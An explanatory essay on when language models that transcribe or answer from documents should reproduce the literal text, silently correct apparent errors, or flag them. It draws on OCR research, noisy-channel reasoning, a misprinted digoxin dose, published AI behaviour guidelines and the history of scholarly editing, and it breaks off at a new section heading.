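# When language models should report what a document says rather than what is probably true

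## Three things a report can aim at: the words written, the words meant and the facts

People increasingly ask language models to transcribe documents, quote them or answer questions from their contents. The resulting report can be accurate to the words on the page, to the words the writer probably meant, or to the facts the writer was trying to state. A model that is supposed to report the words on the page may substitute one of the other two, with nothing in its output to show the change. Researchers who study this substitution in page transcription call it "rewriting" or "silent normalization".

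A long public report contains the misprint "enable theme to provide". In a test reported in the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a Google model converted the report to text and wrote "enable them to provide". That is almost certainly what the writer meant, but it doesn't match the printed words.

The *inscribed text* is the characters actually on the page or in the file, including any mistakes, here "theme". The *intended text* is what the writer most probably meant to write, here "them". Whether the measure would really enable those people to provide anything is a question of fact that neither spelling settles. All three can differ. Suppose a page says a bridge opened in 1793, the writer's notes show that she meant 1973, and the bridge in fact opened in 1974. The right date to report depends on whether the question is what the page says, what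 she meant to write or when the bridge opened.

Different readers need different answers. A proofreader needs 1793, because the job is to find such slips, and a transcription that silently corrects them is useless for that. A translator would usually rather have 1973. Someone planning the bridge's anniversary needs 1974 and has little interest in the document itself. It is not always obvious which answer a reader needs. The DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible formats, holds that its converters should give people who use screen readers what the author wrote, not a tidied version. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) names legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts as areas that may require literal transcription.

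*Literal fidelity* means that a report matches the text as written. A *silent correction* is a change to the source that the report does not mark, and "them" is an example. It does no harm to a reader who wanted the intended text, but a reader who wanted the text as written cannot tell from the report that it was changed.

"The inscribed text" can be ambiguous, because a PDF file may hold a picture of each page and, underneath it, a separate layer of stored characters. In the document that the DAISY Consortium used, the picture shows "COVID" and the stored layer has "COvID". Software that extracts the stored layer copies this error exactly, because it does no character recognition or correction. Anyone who asks for a literal report of such a file has to specify which text they mean.

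### How software reads a page

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts page images into text. Traditional systems build up the text from the shapes on the page. Smith's *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* describes one such system, Tesseract, which Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994 and later released as open source. Tesseract traces the outlines of the marks, gathers them into blobs, sorts the blobs into lines and splits the lines into words at the gaps. A classifier then compares short pieces of each character's outline with stored prototypes. If a word matches poorly, the software tries cutting joined characters apart or putting broken ones together. It uses the words it recognises well to train a second classifier on the document's fonts.

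A language model's basic training is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across a very large body of text. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Older n-gram models rely on counts of how often a word follows the few words before it, while current models use neural networks that process far more of the preceding text. A model trained on ordinary prose learns that "them" is common after "enable" and "theme" is rare.

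A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. In the typical design, as Lee and colleagues describe it, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector projects those features into the space the language model uses for words, and the language model generates the transcription token by token. Each token depends on both the image and the text so far, but the design does not fix how much weight each carries. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, point out that such models may rely on linguistic expectations when visual evidence is weak or unfamiliar.

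Traditional OCR can also use knowledge of language to choose between readings, though it relies on it less than vision-language models do. Lee and colleagues write that traditional systems have essentially no language prior, a *prior* being what a reader or model expects before looking at the document in hand. That is fair as a comparison with vision-language models, but it slightly oversimplifies how traditional systems work. Smith writes that Tesseract contains "relatively little linguistic analysis", but it does contain some. For each way of cutting a word into characters, the engine compares the best frequent word, the best dictionary word, the best raw string of shapes and a few other candidates, multiplying the score of each by a different factor.

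A character-recognition system can also learn expectations about text that nobody deliberately built into it. In *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018) trained a neural network to recognise characters, with no separate language model, on 32,180 sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*. They tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights* in fonts it had not been trained on, first in normal order and then with the letters shuffled. Both versions contained the same characters, so a network that relied on shapes alone should have done about equally well on each. In Arial Narrow, it got 0.5% of characters wrong in the normal sentences and 2.9% in the shuffled ones. The gap was smaller in the other two fonts (2.4% against 2.6%, and 7.2% against 8.6%). Further tests on letter sequences of different lengths suggested that the network used up to about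 five characters of context.

Those percentages are character error rates. To compute one, take the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the output from the correct text, and divide by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate is the same calculation on words:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct text

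Measured against the printed phrase "enable theme to provide", the output "enable them to provide" has a word error rate of 25% (one wrong word in four) and a character error rate of about 4% (one missing character in 23). If the output is measured against the intended text instead, both rates are zero. The rates also don't distinguish between kinds of error. The misreading "tbeme" would also count as one wrong word, but a reader would spot it at once and would have no reason to suspect "them". In a document of 70,000 words, one such error raises the word error rate by little more than a thousandth of a percentage point.

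### Weighing the print against expectation

The standard way to describe how evidence and expectation combine is the noisy-channel model, which treats what a reader observes as a distorted version of something hidden. For a page image the formula is

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability that the page carries a certain text, given the image. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the image would be if the page carried that text. The second is the prior probability of the text. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which also divides by the probability of the image, but that number is the same for every candidate text, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, trace the combination of prior and likelihood to Raviv's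 1967 work on character recognition at IBM. Its use in spelling correction began only around 1990.

The prior helps with transcription. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Durrett and Klein (2013), in *Unsupervised Transcription of Historical Documents*, used this formula to build a system that transcribes court proceedings and newspapers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A character-level language model supplies the prior, and the likelihood models the printing process, with terms for the width of each piece of type, the amount of ink, the height at which the letter sat and the noise in the pixels. The system made 47% fewer word errors than Tesseract and 31% fewer than a leading commercial program, though part of that gain came from learning each document's typeface rather than from the prior. More generally, *Revisiting N-Gram Models* (2024) reports that researchers add explicit language models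 to text recognisers because distorted and noisy documents are hard to read without them.

How much harm a prior can do depends on what it is a prior of. The numbers in the following table are invented, for a slightly blurred scan with only two candidates. In the first two rows, the image is 9,000 times as probable if the word is "theme" as if it is "them".

| Prior odds, "theme" to "them" | Evidence from the print | Resulting odds | Probability of "theme" |
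|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 | 9,000 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 | about 8% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 9,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 to 1,000 | none (a blot hides the ending) | 1 to 1,000 | about 0.1% |

The prior in the first row might come from carefully edited prose, where "enable theme to" almost never occurs. The prior in the second row allows for misprints, with "theme" appearing by mistake once for every thousand times "them" appears in such a phrase. The print is identical in the two rows, but the more probable reading changes from "them" to "theme".

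The *intended* word is "them" throughout. The writer or typesetter may put down the wrong letters, and the image may then show those letters badly. Transcription has to correct only for the bad image, while spelling correction fixes the wrong letters. Both use the same formula with a different hidden quantity, so it is easy to mistake one task for the other while doing it.

A spelling example from Jurafsky and Martin shows the difference. Someone has typed "two of thew". *Thew* is a rare word for muscular strength, so the typist may have meant it. If people mistype one word in twenty, "the" scores about 35 times as high as "thew", and a spelling corrector changes the word. Jurafsky and Martin add that a lower error rate might reverse the decision. If errors were fifty times rarer, and the probability of this particular slip fell in proportion, "thew" would score higher, by roughly three to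 two. Assuming that writers make many errors therefore makes a corrector more likely to change odd letters, but it makes a transcriber more likely to believe that the odd letters are really there.

No single value of that assumption suits every document. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates of spelling errors that range from 1–2% in careful retyping of printed text to 10–15% in web queries. They also cite studies in which 25–40% of spelling errors are valid English words, such as "theme", so a dictionary lookup would not catch them. The basic method also makes mistakes on correct text, replacing rare words, such as names, with more common ones. More careful correctors therefore change a word only if the alternative scores higher by a set margin.

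Engineers can also give the two factors unequal weight by raising the prior to a power that they tune on test data. With a power of 1.5, the probability of "theme" in the second row of the table would drop from 90% to about 22%, on the same print and with the same prior. A vision-language model learns to estimate the text directly from the image, so it has no separate prior and likelihood to reweight, but we can still judge its output against the formula. On sharp, clean print, the evidence for "theme" would be far stronger than 9,000 to 1 and would overwhelm either prior. A model that still writes "them" in that case is either giving the image too little weight or in effect estimating what the writer meant.

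### What an instruction not to infer can mean

Using expectations to decide which letters are on the page is part of reading. Replacing those letters with better ones is not.

We can tell them apart by imagining a different page. If the print changed from "theme" to "them", a reading would change too. Output that follows the prior in the first row of the table would be "them" in both cases, so it carries no information about the disputed letter. This is *prior-driven reconstruction*, meaning output that follows the prior where the document says something else or is illegible. It can still be correct, because a model that predicts well will often predict the words on the page. A correct transcription is therefore weak evidence that the model read them. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) examined DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that compresses page images to save computation.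 Under compression, the model's accuracy fell to about 20% when the text provided no linguistic cues.

Lee and colleagues distinguish filling a gap where evidence is missing from overriding clearly visible evidence because it is improbable. Reconstruction covers both. The third row of the table is a gap. A blot hides the end of the word and the image fits both candidates equally well, so the resulting odds are just the prior odds. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a system that fills such gaps on purpose, treating areas under large ink blots as unobserved and predicting the hidden text from what surrounds it. "Them" may be an excellent guess, but a reader cannot tell it apart from the words that were actually read unless the output marks it.

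A *no-inference instruction* is an explicit order to reproduce or use only what the document contains, without correcting, completing or adding. In one of the transcription studies, the DAISY Consortium told its model to transcribe "character for character" and to leave spelling, grammar and word choice alone even where the text is clearly wrong. In another, Lee and colleagues first warned the model that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, then told it to transcribe everything exactly as it appears. The order makes the inscribed text the target, while the warning moves the formula's prior from the first row of the table towards the second.

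Neither wording can mean that the model should use no expectations. The character recogniser that Sabir and colleagues trained acquired expectations that nobody had asked for. Doing without them would also make literal reports worse. In small type, "rn" and "m" can be impossible to tell apart, and a reader with no expectations would be as likely to report "modem history" as "modern history". Treating every string of letters as equally likely is itself a prior, and a very bad one for almost any real document. According to Karamolegkou and colleagues, expectations can improve recognition when they "complement rather than replace visual evidence".

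The instruction therefore limits what the model may put in the report, but the model can still use anything that helps it identify the letters. If the print no longer shows which of several readings is right, the model must leave a gap or mark its guess to follow the instruction. It has to make some decisions even when the page is clean. For example, the DAISY Consortium's prompt allowed the model to rejoin words split by a hyphen at the end of a line, which treats a printed hyphen as layout. Scholarly editors would say that all transcription involves this sort of judgement.

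The definition applies to questions about a document as well as to transcription. If a user asks when the bridge opened according to the page, a model under a no-inference instruction should answer 1793, whatever it learned about the bridge in training. The model still needs a good deal of knowledge to understand the sentence, for instance to work out that "it" refers to the bridge, but it may not replace the printed date with 1973 or 1974.

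## Deciding whether to report, to correct or to do both

The literal text matters wherever someone may later rely on the exact characters. A lawyer who quotes a contract needs the clause the parties signed, even if one word is plainly wrong, because the parties may argue over that word. Historians can use odd spellings to work out who wrote a letter or where the writer grew up, and correcting the spellings removes that evidence.

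The same goes for marking student work. If a model transcribes a handwritten spelling test and writes "necessary" where the pupil wrote "neccesary", the pupil gets a mark for a word they misspelled. That correction would probably be harmless in a history exam, but changing 1067 to 1066 would not.

Models should copy identifiers, such as account numbers and part numbers, exactly as written, because context rarely shows how to correct them. The words around a misprinted word often show what the writer meant, but the text around an account number doesn't show what its seventh digit should be. Some identifiers end in a check digit computed from the other digits. If the check digit doesn't match, the model can report the mismatch but can't tell which digit to correct.

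Corrected text is better for casual reading and rough dictation. Someone who dictates a message doesn't want the false starts and "ums", and she can quickly check the corrected text because she knows what she meant to say. Few other readers can check it this way. Search works best with both versions, because a page where "receive" is misprinted as "recieve" should appear in searches for either spelling.

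| Use | Text to give | What to do about suspected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal evidence and quotations | Literal | Note them outside the quoted words |
| Identifiers | Literal | Report a failed check digit, but don't guess |
| Medical records | Literal | Warn next to the entry |
| Marking student work | Literal | Leave them to the teacher |
| Historical sources | Literal, plus a corrected version if readers need one | Note them |
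| Search | Both, in the index | No note needed |
| Casual reading and rough dictation | Corrected | Flag changes to names, numbers or meaning |

Editors have several notations for such notes, which a later section describes.

### When a silent correction pays

Suppose a model suspects a mistake and has a correction in mind. Let p be the chance that the correction is right, g the reader's gain from it if it is right, and l the reader's loss if it is wrong, both measured against a literal report. A silent correction beats the literal report only if

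p × g > (1 − p) × l

For a word in a quoted contract, reasonable values might be p = 0.95, g = 1 and l = 50, because a right correction saves the reader a moment's puzzlement and a wrong one misstates what the parties agreed. The left side is then 0.95 and the right side is 2.5, so the model should leave the word alone even though its correction would be right nineteen times out of twenty. To justify correcting the word, the odds that the correction is right have to exceed l/g. Here they are 19 to 1 and would need to be better than 50 to 1, which means a p above about 98%.

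People can easily overestimate how likely a model's correction is to be right. A model may transcribe 99.9% of words correctly and still be wrong about many of the words it changes, because those tend to be surnames, dialect and technical terms. A wrong correction can also do more harm than it seems to when it is made silently, because it removes the oddity that might have prompted the reader to check.

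A model can also report the literal text and flag the suspected mistake. How well that works depends on the reader. Let r be the share of right suggestions that readers accept, s the share of wrong suggestions that they accept, and c the cost of reading the note. The average value of a flagged report, compared with a literal report that has no note, is

p × r × g − (1 − p) × s × l − c

The table below uses invented values: p = 0.95, r = 0.9, s = 0.1 and c = 0.1.

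| Case | g | l | Literal, no note | Silent correction | Literal with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprint in a novel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Word in a quoted contract | 1 | 50 | 0 | −1.55 | 0.51 |
| Dangerous error in a dose | 50 | 50 | 0 | 45.0 | 42.4 |

The note isn't worth the interruption in the novel. The flag is clearly best for the contract, because the reader gets most of the benefit if the suggestion is right and can reject it if it's wrong.

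The dose is a harder case. When the document's own mistake is dangerous, a literal report with no note is by far the worst choice, and silent correction scores slightly higher than flagging because one reader in ten ignores the flag. Flagging scores higher if a more prominent warning raises r to 0.99, which brings its score to 46.7, or if the model's confidence in the correction is lower. At p = 0.8 and the original r, flagging scores 34.9 and silent correction scores 30.

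Reporting what the document says and flagging any suspected mistake is usually best, but not always. If readers accept every suggestion without checking, a flag has the same effect as a silent correction and gives them more to read. Readers who see forty notes about commas may also start skipping notes and miss one about a dose. If a passage looks wrong but the writer's meaning is unclear, the model can flag it without suggesting a correction, so that readers don't accept a wrong one.

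### A dose that looks ten times too high

Suppose a hospital sends a man home with a letter that lists "digoxin 1.25 mg once daily". Digoxin is a heart drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one, and a common daily dose for adults is 0.125 mg. The man's daughter photographs the letter and asks a model what dose the letter gives. The photograph is sharp, so there is no doubt about what the letter says.

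Silently correcting the dose to "0.125 mg once a day" would be a bad answer. The doctor may well have meant that, but the daughter would believe that the letter says it. She would have no reason to ring the hospital, and the mistake would stay in the letter, where the next doctor or pharmacist might miss it. The guess could also be wrong. Some patients take 0.25 mg a day, which is one wrong digit away from 1.25, so the model may have halved the dose. Doctors sometimes give more than 1 mg over the first day to start treatment quickly, and someone may have copied that figure into the letter by mistake.

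The literal answer, "1.25 mg once a day" with no warning, is accurate but bad. If the pharmacy has supplied 0.125 mg tablets, she may count out ten of them.

A good answer would be: "The letter says 1.25 mg once a day. That is ten times a common daily dose and may be a misplaced decimal point. He shouldn't take this dose until the hospital or a pharmacist has confirmed it. If he has already taken it, he needs urgent medical help." This tells the daughter what the letter says, why it looks wrong and who can check it, without the model prescribing a dose of its own.

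If she asked for a transcription instead, the model should keep "1.25 mg" in it and put the warning outside it. A no-inference instruction allows this, because a separate comment doesn't alter the transcribed text, but a stricter instruction may not. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer tells the model to reply with only a single haiku, and any extra text counts as a failure. Similarly, an instruction to output only the transcription leaves no place for a warning. Developers who process medical documents should give the model a separate field for comments. If they haven't, breaking the format seems less bad than passing on a possibly fatal dose without comment.

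### Why "the letter says X" is not a claim that X

"The letter says 1.25 mg" is true if the letter contains that dose, whatever dose the man should take. A *sincere assertion* is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. Here the model sincerely asserts that the letter gives this dose, but only reports the letter's claim about the drug. Similarly, a court interpreter who translates a witness's lie hasn't lied, and would be failing at her job if she replaced the lie with the truth.

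A model that silently corrects the dose may say something false. The daughter asked what the letter says, and "0.125 mg" is a false answer to that question even if it is the right dose.

An accurate report of what a letter says can still mislead if it omits a warning about an obvious danger, because people usually ask in order to act on the letter and expect to be told about such a danger. The wording of the question also matters. If the daughter asks how much her father should take and the model replies "1.25 mg" without adding "the letter says", it is recommending the dose rather than reporting it.

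### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, takes this to mean that a person's real wishes matter more than the exact wording of a request.

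A model should follow the intent of the people instructing it, who usually didn't write the document. This doesn't give it general permission to tidy up documents. A user who asks for an exact copy wants the writer's mistakes included. If the model corrected them to match what the writer meant, it would be following the writer's intent instead of the user's.

OpenAI also warns against guessing too freely at what users want. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it criticises both models that follow instructions "only literally" and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a person might reconsider a request, the model may raise the point but should not act as if the person had already changed their mind. For a document with a suspected error, this implies that the model should report the text, flag the suspected error and let the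 user decide what to do.

The Spec's value of honesty and transparency also applies to copying. It means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that changes words and presents the result as an exact copy is untruthful about what it did. A model that guesses at a blotted word without saying so hides its uncertainty.

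The OpenAI Model Spec's new section on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool output, comes closest to a rule about disclosure. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that models should distinguish what a user said from what they inferred themselves, and should state their assumption or ask in unclear, sensitive or costly cases. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically checks with the user first if the bank details have changed, rather than deciding on its own whether the change is a mistake, fraud or genuine.

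The October 2025 version of the Spec gives instructions in quoted text, images and tool output no authority by default (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. If a scanned form contains the sentence "correct any misprints when copying", the model should copy that sentence but not obey it, unless the user wants otherwise.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to the goals behind them. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request or answers within a framework that is clear from context. For example, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. The same reasoning applies to reporting what a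 document says. Anthropic also asks Claude to be open about its confidence, to share relevant information by default and not to deliberately mislead people with technically true statements. Those norms count against both bad answers about digoxin.

All of this applies general rules. Anthropic's constitution has no passage specifically on transcription, and neither Constantin nor Cornelißen mentions one in the new Spec. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But a false premise in a user's question differs from a false statement in a document, which the user may already know is false and may want copied for that reason. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Whether to keep a misprint when the user hasn't mentioned misprints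 is one such difficult case.

Published rules are also only partial evidence of how models behave. Guo and Wolfe tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering an earlier version of the Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which graded all the answers, including its own. The prompts were text-only and mostly simple, so the results don't show how often a model silently changes the text of a scanned page.

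### Should models correct by default?

There is a reasonable case for correcting errors. Most people who give a model a scan want text they can use. They would have changed "enable theme" to "enable them" themselves, and they may be annoyed to get the misprint back with a note attached. Many errors are also accidents introduced by a typist or an earlier scanning program. Someone who acts on a false document can come to harm, so it can seem perverse for a model to repeat a falsehood it has recognised.

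The argument about usable text is strong for casual reading, and the numbers for the novel support it. It is weaker once the user shares the text. Someone who wants a quick readable copy today may paste a paragraph of it into a complaint or a news story next month. If the model silently corrected that paragraph, nobody can recover the original without going back to the source, whereas anyone can still correct a literal copy. The preference for clean text also mostly concerns small slips, and a reader who is glad to have a misprint fixed may be unhappy to find that the model has changed a surname.

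The digoxin case shows that, to avoid harm, a reader needs to know about the mistake, and a silent correction hides it. If the family notices a warning, it protects the patient as well as a correction would, and it also gives the hospital a chance to fix its records. A warning can fail if the document goes straight into software that ignores notes, or to a reader who can't judge them. Even then, holding the entry back for a person to check is usually safer than changing it without telling anyone.

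Correcting by default is defensible in a dictation or light-reading product whose users know that it corrects. It is a poor default for a general assistant, which can't predict where its output will end up.

### When the user gave no instruction

Users rarely say whether they want literal or corrected text, but their wording often indicates it. "Transcribe", "quote", "copy" and "extract" call for literal text, and "clean up" calls for corrected text. The intended use and the type of content are also clues. Text for a court filing should be literal even if the user asked casually. A model making a readable version of an old letter can fix the spelling of ordinary words, but it should leave names, numbers, dates and quotations as they are and flag any that look wrong.

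Some questions don't show whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one. If someone uploads the page about the bridge and asks when it opened, the model can reply that the page says 1793, that this looks like a slip for 1973 and that the bridge opened in 1974. That reply takes one sentence and answers both versions of the question. It also follows the Spec, under which, in Mowshowitz's summary, a model should cover all its bases on an ambiguous question if it can.

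A request from another occasion is weak evidence of what a user wants now. Cornelißen notes that a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. A user who wanted a tidy version of her notes last week hasn't asked for tidy versions of her bank statements. Inferred preferences must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority.

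Asking the user makes sense if the literal and corrected versions would differ in ways that matter and one answer would settle many decisions, for example before a model starts on a 300-page archive. For a single misprint, a question takes more of the user's time than a note would. In an unattended batch job nobody can answer, so the model should keep the literal text and list its suspected errors separately. Anyone who wants a clean copy can then apply the corrections they agree with.

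## What scholarly editors learned about literal and corrected texts

Scholars who publish old letters, diaries and plays have to decide whether to print exactly what is on the page or change the text to make it easier to read or closer to what the writer meant. They have developed several policies for this, and they have long argued over which changes an editor may make without telling the reader.

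### One letter under four policies

In an invented example, an eighteenth-century letter survives only in a clerk's copy. The "y" in the copy's "ye" stands for thorn, an old letter for the sound "th", so the word is "the".

| Policy | Printed text |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic | I recd yr Letter & have sent ye Corn by Capt Hall. Pray keep it dry and and safe from ye Catts. |
| Lightly normalised | I received your Letter and have sent the Corn by Capt. Hall. Pray keep it dry and safe from the Catts. |
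| Modernised | I received your letter and have sent the corn by Captain Hall. Pray keep it dry and safe from the cats. |
| Critical | I recd yr Letter & have sent ye Corn by Capt Hall. Pray keep it dry and safe from ye Ratts. |

A diplomatic text (named after diplomatics, the study of old official documents) keeps every letter of the copy, including the repeated "and". A lightly normalised text expands most of the abbreviations and removes the repetition, but keeps "Capt.", the old spelling and the capitals. The modernised text updates those too. It keeps "Pray", because changing that to "Please" would be a kind of translation, not a change of spelling.

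In the critical text, the editor tries to recover the lost original. Here the editor thinks the clerk misread "Ratts" as "Catts", so the critical text has "Ratts", in the old spelling. Correcting the wording is a separate decision from modernizing the spelling, and an editor can do either without the other.

Driscoll, in *Levels of transcription*, describes a scale that runs from strictly diplomatic to fully modernised. People who don't know the old conventions can barely read a strictly diplomatic transcription, and it is questionable whether a fully modernised text is still a transcription. Editors use names such as "semi-diplomatic" for the levels in between, but their practice varies so much that Driscoll finds it more useful to ask separately how the transcriber treats letter forms, punctuation, capitals, layout, abbreviations and apparent errors.

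"Diplomatic" has more than one meaning. In Driscoll's strictest version, slips of the pen stay uncorrected and lines break where they do in the source. *The Conventions of Textual Treatment*, a chapter of *A Guide to Documentary Editing* by Mary-Jo Kline and Susan Holbrook Perdue (2008), allows a diplomatic editor to move the date to the top of a letter and to supply missing words, as long as brackets enclose every correction. Someone who asks a model for "a diplomatic transcription" therefore hasn't specified whether it should correct a repeated word such as "and and".

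### Wording against spelling and punctuation

Many policies keep a writer's words and tidy everything else. The usual way to separate the two comes from *The Rationale of Copy-Text* (1950) by W. W. Greg, a British scholar of Renaissance drama. Greg called the elements that affect the author's meaning *substantives*, and called spelling, punctuation and other matters of presentation *accidentals*.

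Greg drew the distinction to help editors choose between printings that disagree when an author's manuscript is lost. He observed that later printers usually kept the words of earlier printings but felt free to update the spelling and punctuation. The earliest printing is therefore normally the best guide to the author's accidentals. Greg advised editors to follow it for those but to judge differences in wording one by one, since an author may have revised the words for a later edition.

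Kline and Perdue quote Greg's warning that the distinction between wording and spelling or punctuation is "practical, not philosophic", and cases that don't fit it are easy to find. "Theme" and "them" differ by one letter, so a transcriber could treat the change as a spelling correction, yet it replaces one word with another. In the hospital letter about digoxin, the decimal point in "1.25 mg" is a punctuation mark, and moving it changes the dose tenfold. An instruction to keep the wording but tidy the spelling and punctuation would arguably allow both changes, so it needs exceptions for names, numbers and any correction that produces a different word.

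### Why knowing a writer's habits is not enough

An editor who has read hundreds of one person's letters may know well how that person normally spelled, punctuated and indented. According to Kline and Perdue, such an editor still "does not have license to exploit this knowledge" by regularising a literal transcription. Readers use the edition as evidence of what the writer put on paper, rather than what she would have written with time to revise.

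Suppose a woman writes "receive" in 200 letters and "recieve" in one. She would almost certainly have accepted the correction, but the misspelling may be the most informative thing about that letter. It could suggest that she was ill or in a hurry, or that somebody else wrote the letter for her. An editor who changes the spelling to match the other 200 letters removes that evidence.

A language model's expectations also come from writing habits, mostly other people's. They reflect how English writers generally spell a word, and often nothing about the person who wrote the page. If 200 letters in the same hand don't justify an editor in changing the 201st, a general tendency in English gives a model even less reason to change what a page says.

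Neither the rule nor a no-inference instruction stops anyone from using such knowledge to read. In another chapter, *Transcribing the Source Text*, Kline and Perdue accept that experienced editors rely on it to tell a scrawled "n" from an "m", often without noticing.

Editors don't always follow the rule strictly. Kline and Perdue also describe editions whose editors correct a writer's lapses from her usual spelling without marking the corrections in the text. But the editors list the changes at the back, so a reader can undo them.

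### The argument over tidied letters

The dispute over tidying texts without marking the changes grew out of the edition of Thomas Jefferson's papers that Julian Boyd began at Princeton during the Second World War. Boyd and his colleague Lyman Butterfield wanted to print manuscripts roughly as a printer of Jefferson's day would have. They based their style sheet on a study of work from Benjamin Franklin's press. Under their rules "&" became "and", except in the names of firms and in "&c", and the letter thorn became "th". Jefferson would have expected a printer to make such changes.

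Butterfield saw that this reasoning didn't apply to everyone. The women of the Adams family had often had no formal schooling in spelling and punctuation, so he changed their letters much less. According to Kline and Perdue, other editors overlooked this limit and applied the same conventions to later periods, when printers no longer followed them, and to people who could barely write.

In *The Editing of Historical Documents* (1978), the literary scholar G. Thomas Tanselle surveyed the historical editions published since the war. He found their statements of method often vague and sometimes contradictory, Kline and Perdue report, and argued that literal transcription would have served readers better than heavy correction. One example of the problem is the historian Samuel Eliot Morison's 1954 instruction to editors to keep the source's capitals and punctuation but "always capitalize the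 first word and put a period at the end" of a sentence.

Tanselle considered the slips and inconsistencies in a private letter part of the evidence about its writer. Unlike a novelist, who expects a publisher to correct the proofs, someone writing to her brother doesn't expect corrections, and an editor who polishes her letter produces a document that never existed.

Partial normalisation can mislead readers in a way that full modernisation does not. Nobody would mistake the modernised letter about the corn for an exact copy, but the lightly normalised one keeps "Catts" and the old capitals, so a reader may well assume that the writer also spelled out "received" and "your". A model's transcription can mislead in the same way. If it preserves three misprints on a page but corrects a fourth, a reader will probably assume that the corrected word was printed that way.

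After reading Tanselle's essay, the critic Peter Shaw withdrew his judgement that historical editors served their readers better than literary editors did. The Jefferson and Adams editions kept their older practice until the early 2000s, but editors of long-running projects have since generally moved towards more literal texts.

### What the historians replied

Some historians thought the literalists neglected their readers. In *Reflections of an Unrepentant Editor*, Reingold (1983) drew on his work on the papers of the physicist Joseph Henry to defend lighter standards. He pointed out that nobody can turn handwriting into print without changing something. Literary editors tried to make up for this with elaborate notes, and he thought the results were sometimes unreadable. Historians cared mainly about what the words meant, while literary editors seemed to him to treat the words as sacred.

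Reingold also objected to the idea that there is one best way to edit documents. He had edited and lightly modernised a volume of documents for undergraduates, and he saw no reason to give students a text of "pristine purity" with a mass of footnotes. He thought the rare scholar who needed every detail should consult the manuscript.

Reingold is right that different readers need different texts, but his advice to consult the manuscript helps only readers who suspect that something is missing and can get to the archive. Boyd and Butterfield similarly expected microfilm to give readers the details that their printed volumes left out, but nobody ever published a microfilm of the Jefferson letters that the project had gathered from many smaller collections. A person who uploads a scan to a model can check the transcription against it, but a colleague who receives the transcription from her may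 not have the scan.

Reingold and Tanselle were closer on disclosure than their tone suggests. Reingold stayed as near to the original as he thought print allowed, and he wanted editors to publicly announce even the smallest routine changes. His own edition kept raised letters and dropped "intrusive dashes". A reader who knows this can allow for it, but still has to trust his judgment about which dashes were intrusive.

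Editors also have less practical reason now to choose a single compromise text. Driscoll notes that one electronic transcription can hold both the original and the corrected forms, so readers can choose which to see. A model can likewise produce both a literal text and a readable one, as long as it makes the literal one first.

### When editors accept a guess

An *emendation* is an editor's replacement of a reading they judge to be wrong. Sometimes the better reading comes from another copy of the text. If no surviving copy has it and the editor works it out from the sense of the passage, the emendation is a *conjecture*.

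Many conjectures are small. Kline and Perdue give an example from one of Nathaniel Hawthorne's notebooks, where he wrote "a little more less". His editors printed "a little more or less" and recorded the added word at the back of the volume.

The most famous conjecture in English concerns the death of Falstaff in Shakespeare's *Henry V*. In the Folio, the collected edition of 1623, the woman describing his death says his nose was as sharp as a pen "and a Table of greene fields". In 1726 Lewis Theobald proposed that Shakespeare had written "a' babbled of green fields", where "a'" means "he". Most editors have accepted this because the printed words make poor sense and the replacement suits both a dying man and the speaker. The replacement also explains the mistake, since "babld" in the handwriting of the time could look very like "table".

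That last point matters a lot because dozens of phrases would make sense in the passage, but few could have turned into "Table". Even so, some critics have defended the Folio's reading.

By these standards "Ratts" is a poor conjecture, because cats foul loose grain and the clerk's "Catts" therefore makes sense as it stands. "Ratts" could explain the error, since a hurried "R" can look like a "C" and rats eat corn, but a careful editor would print "Catts" and mention "Ratts" in a note. Driscoll is similarly strict about missing words. He thinks editors should supply them only if they are very sure of the reconstruction, and otherwise record a gap.

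A user can ask a model to justify a correction in the same way, by explaining what is wrong with the text and how the mistake arose. The explanation is useful but doesn't prove that the correction is right, because a model can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong one.

### Why the odder word is often right

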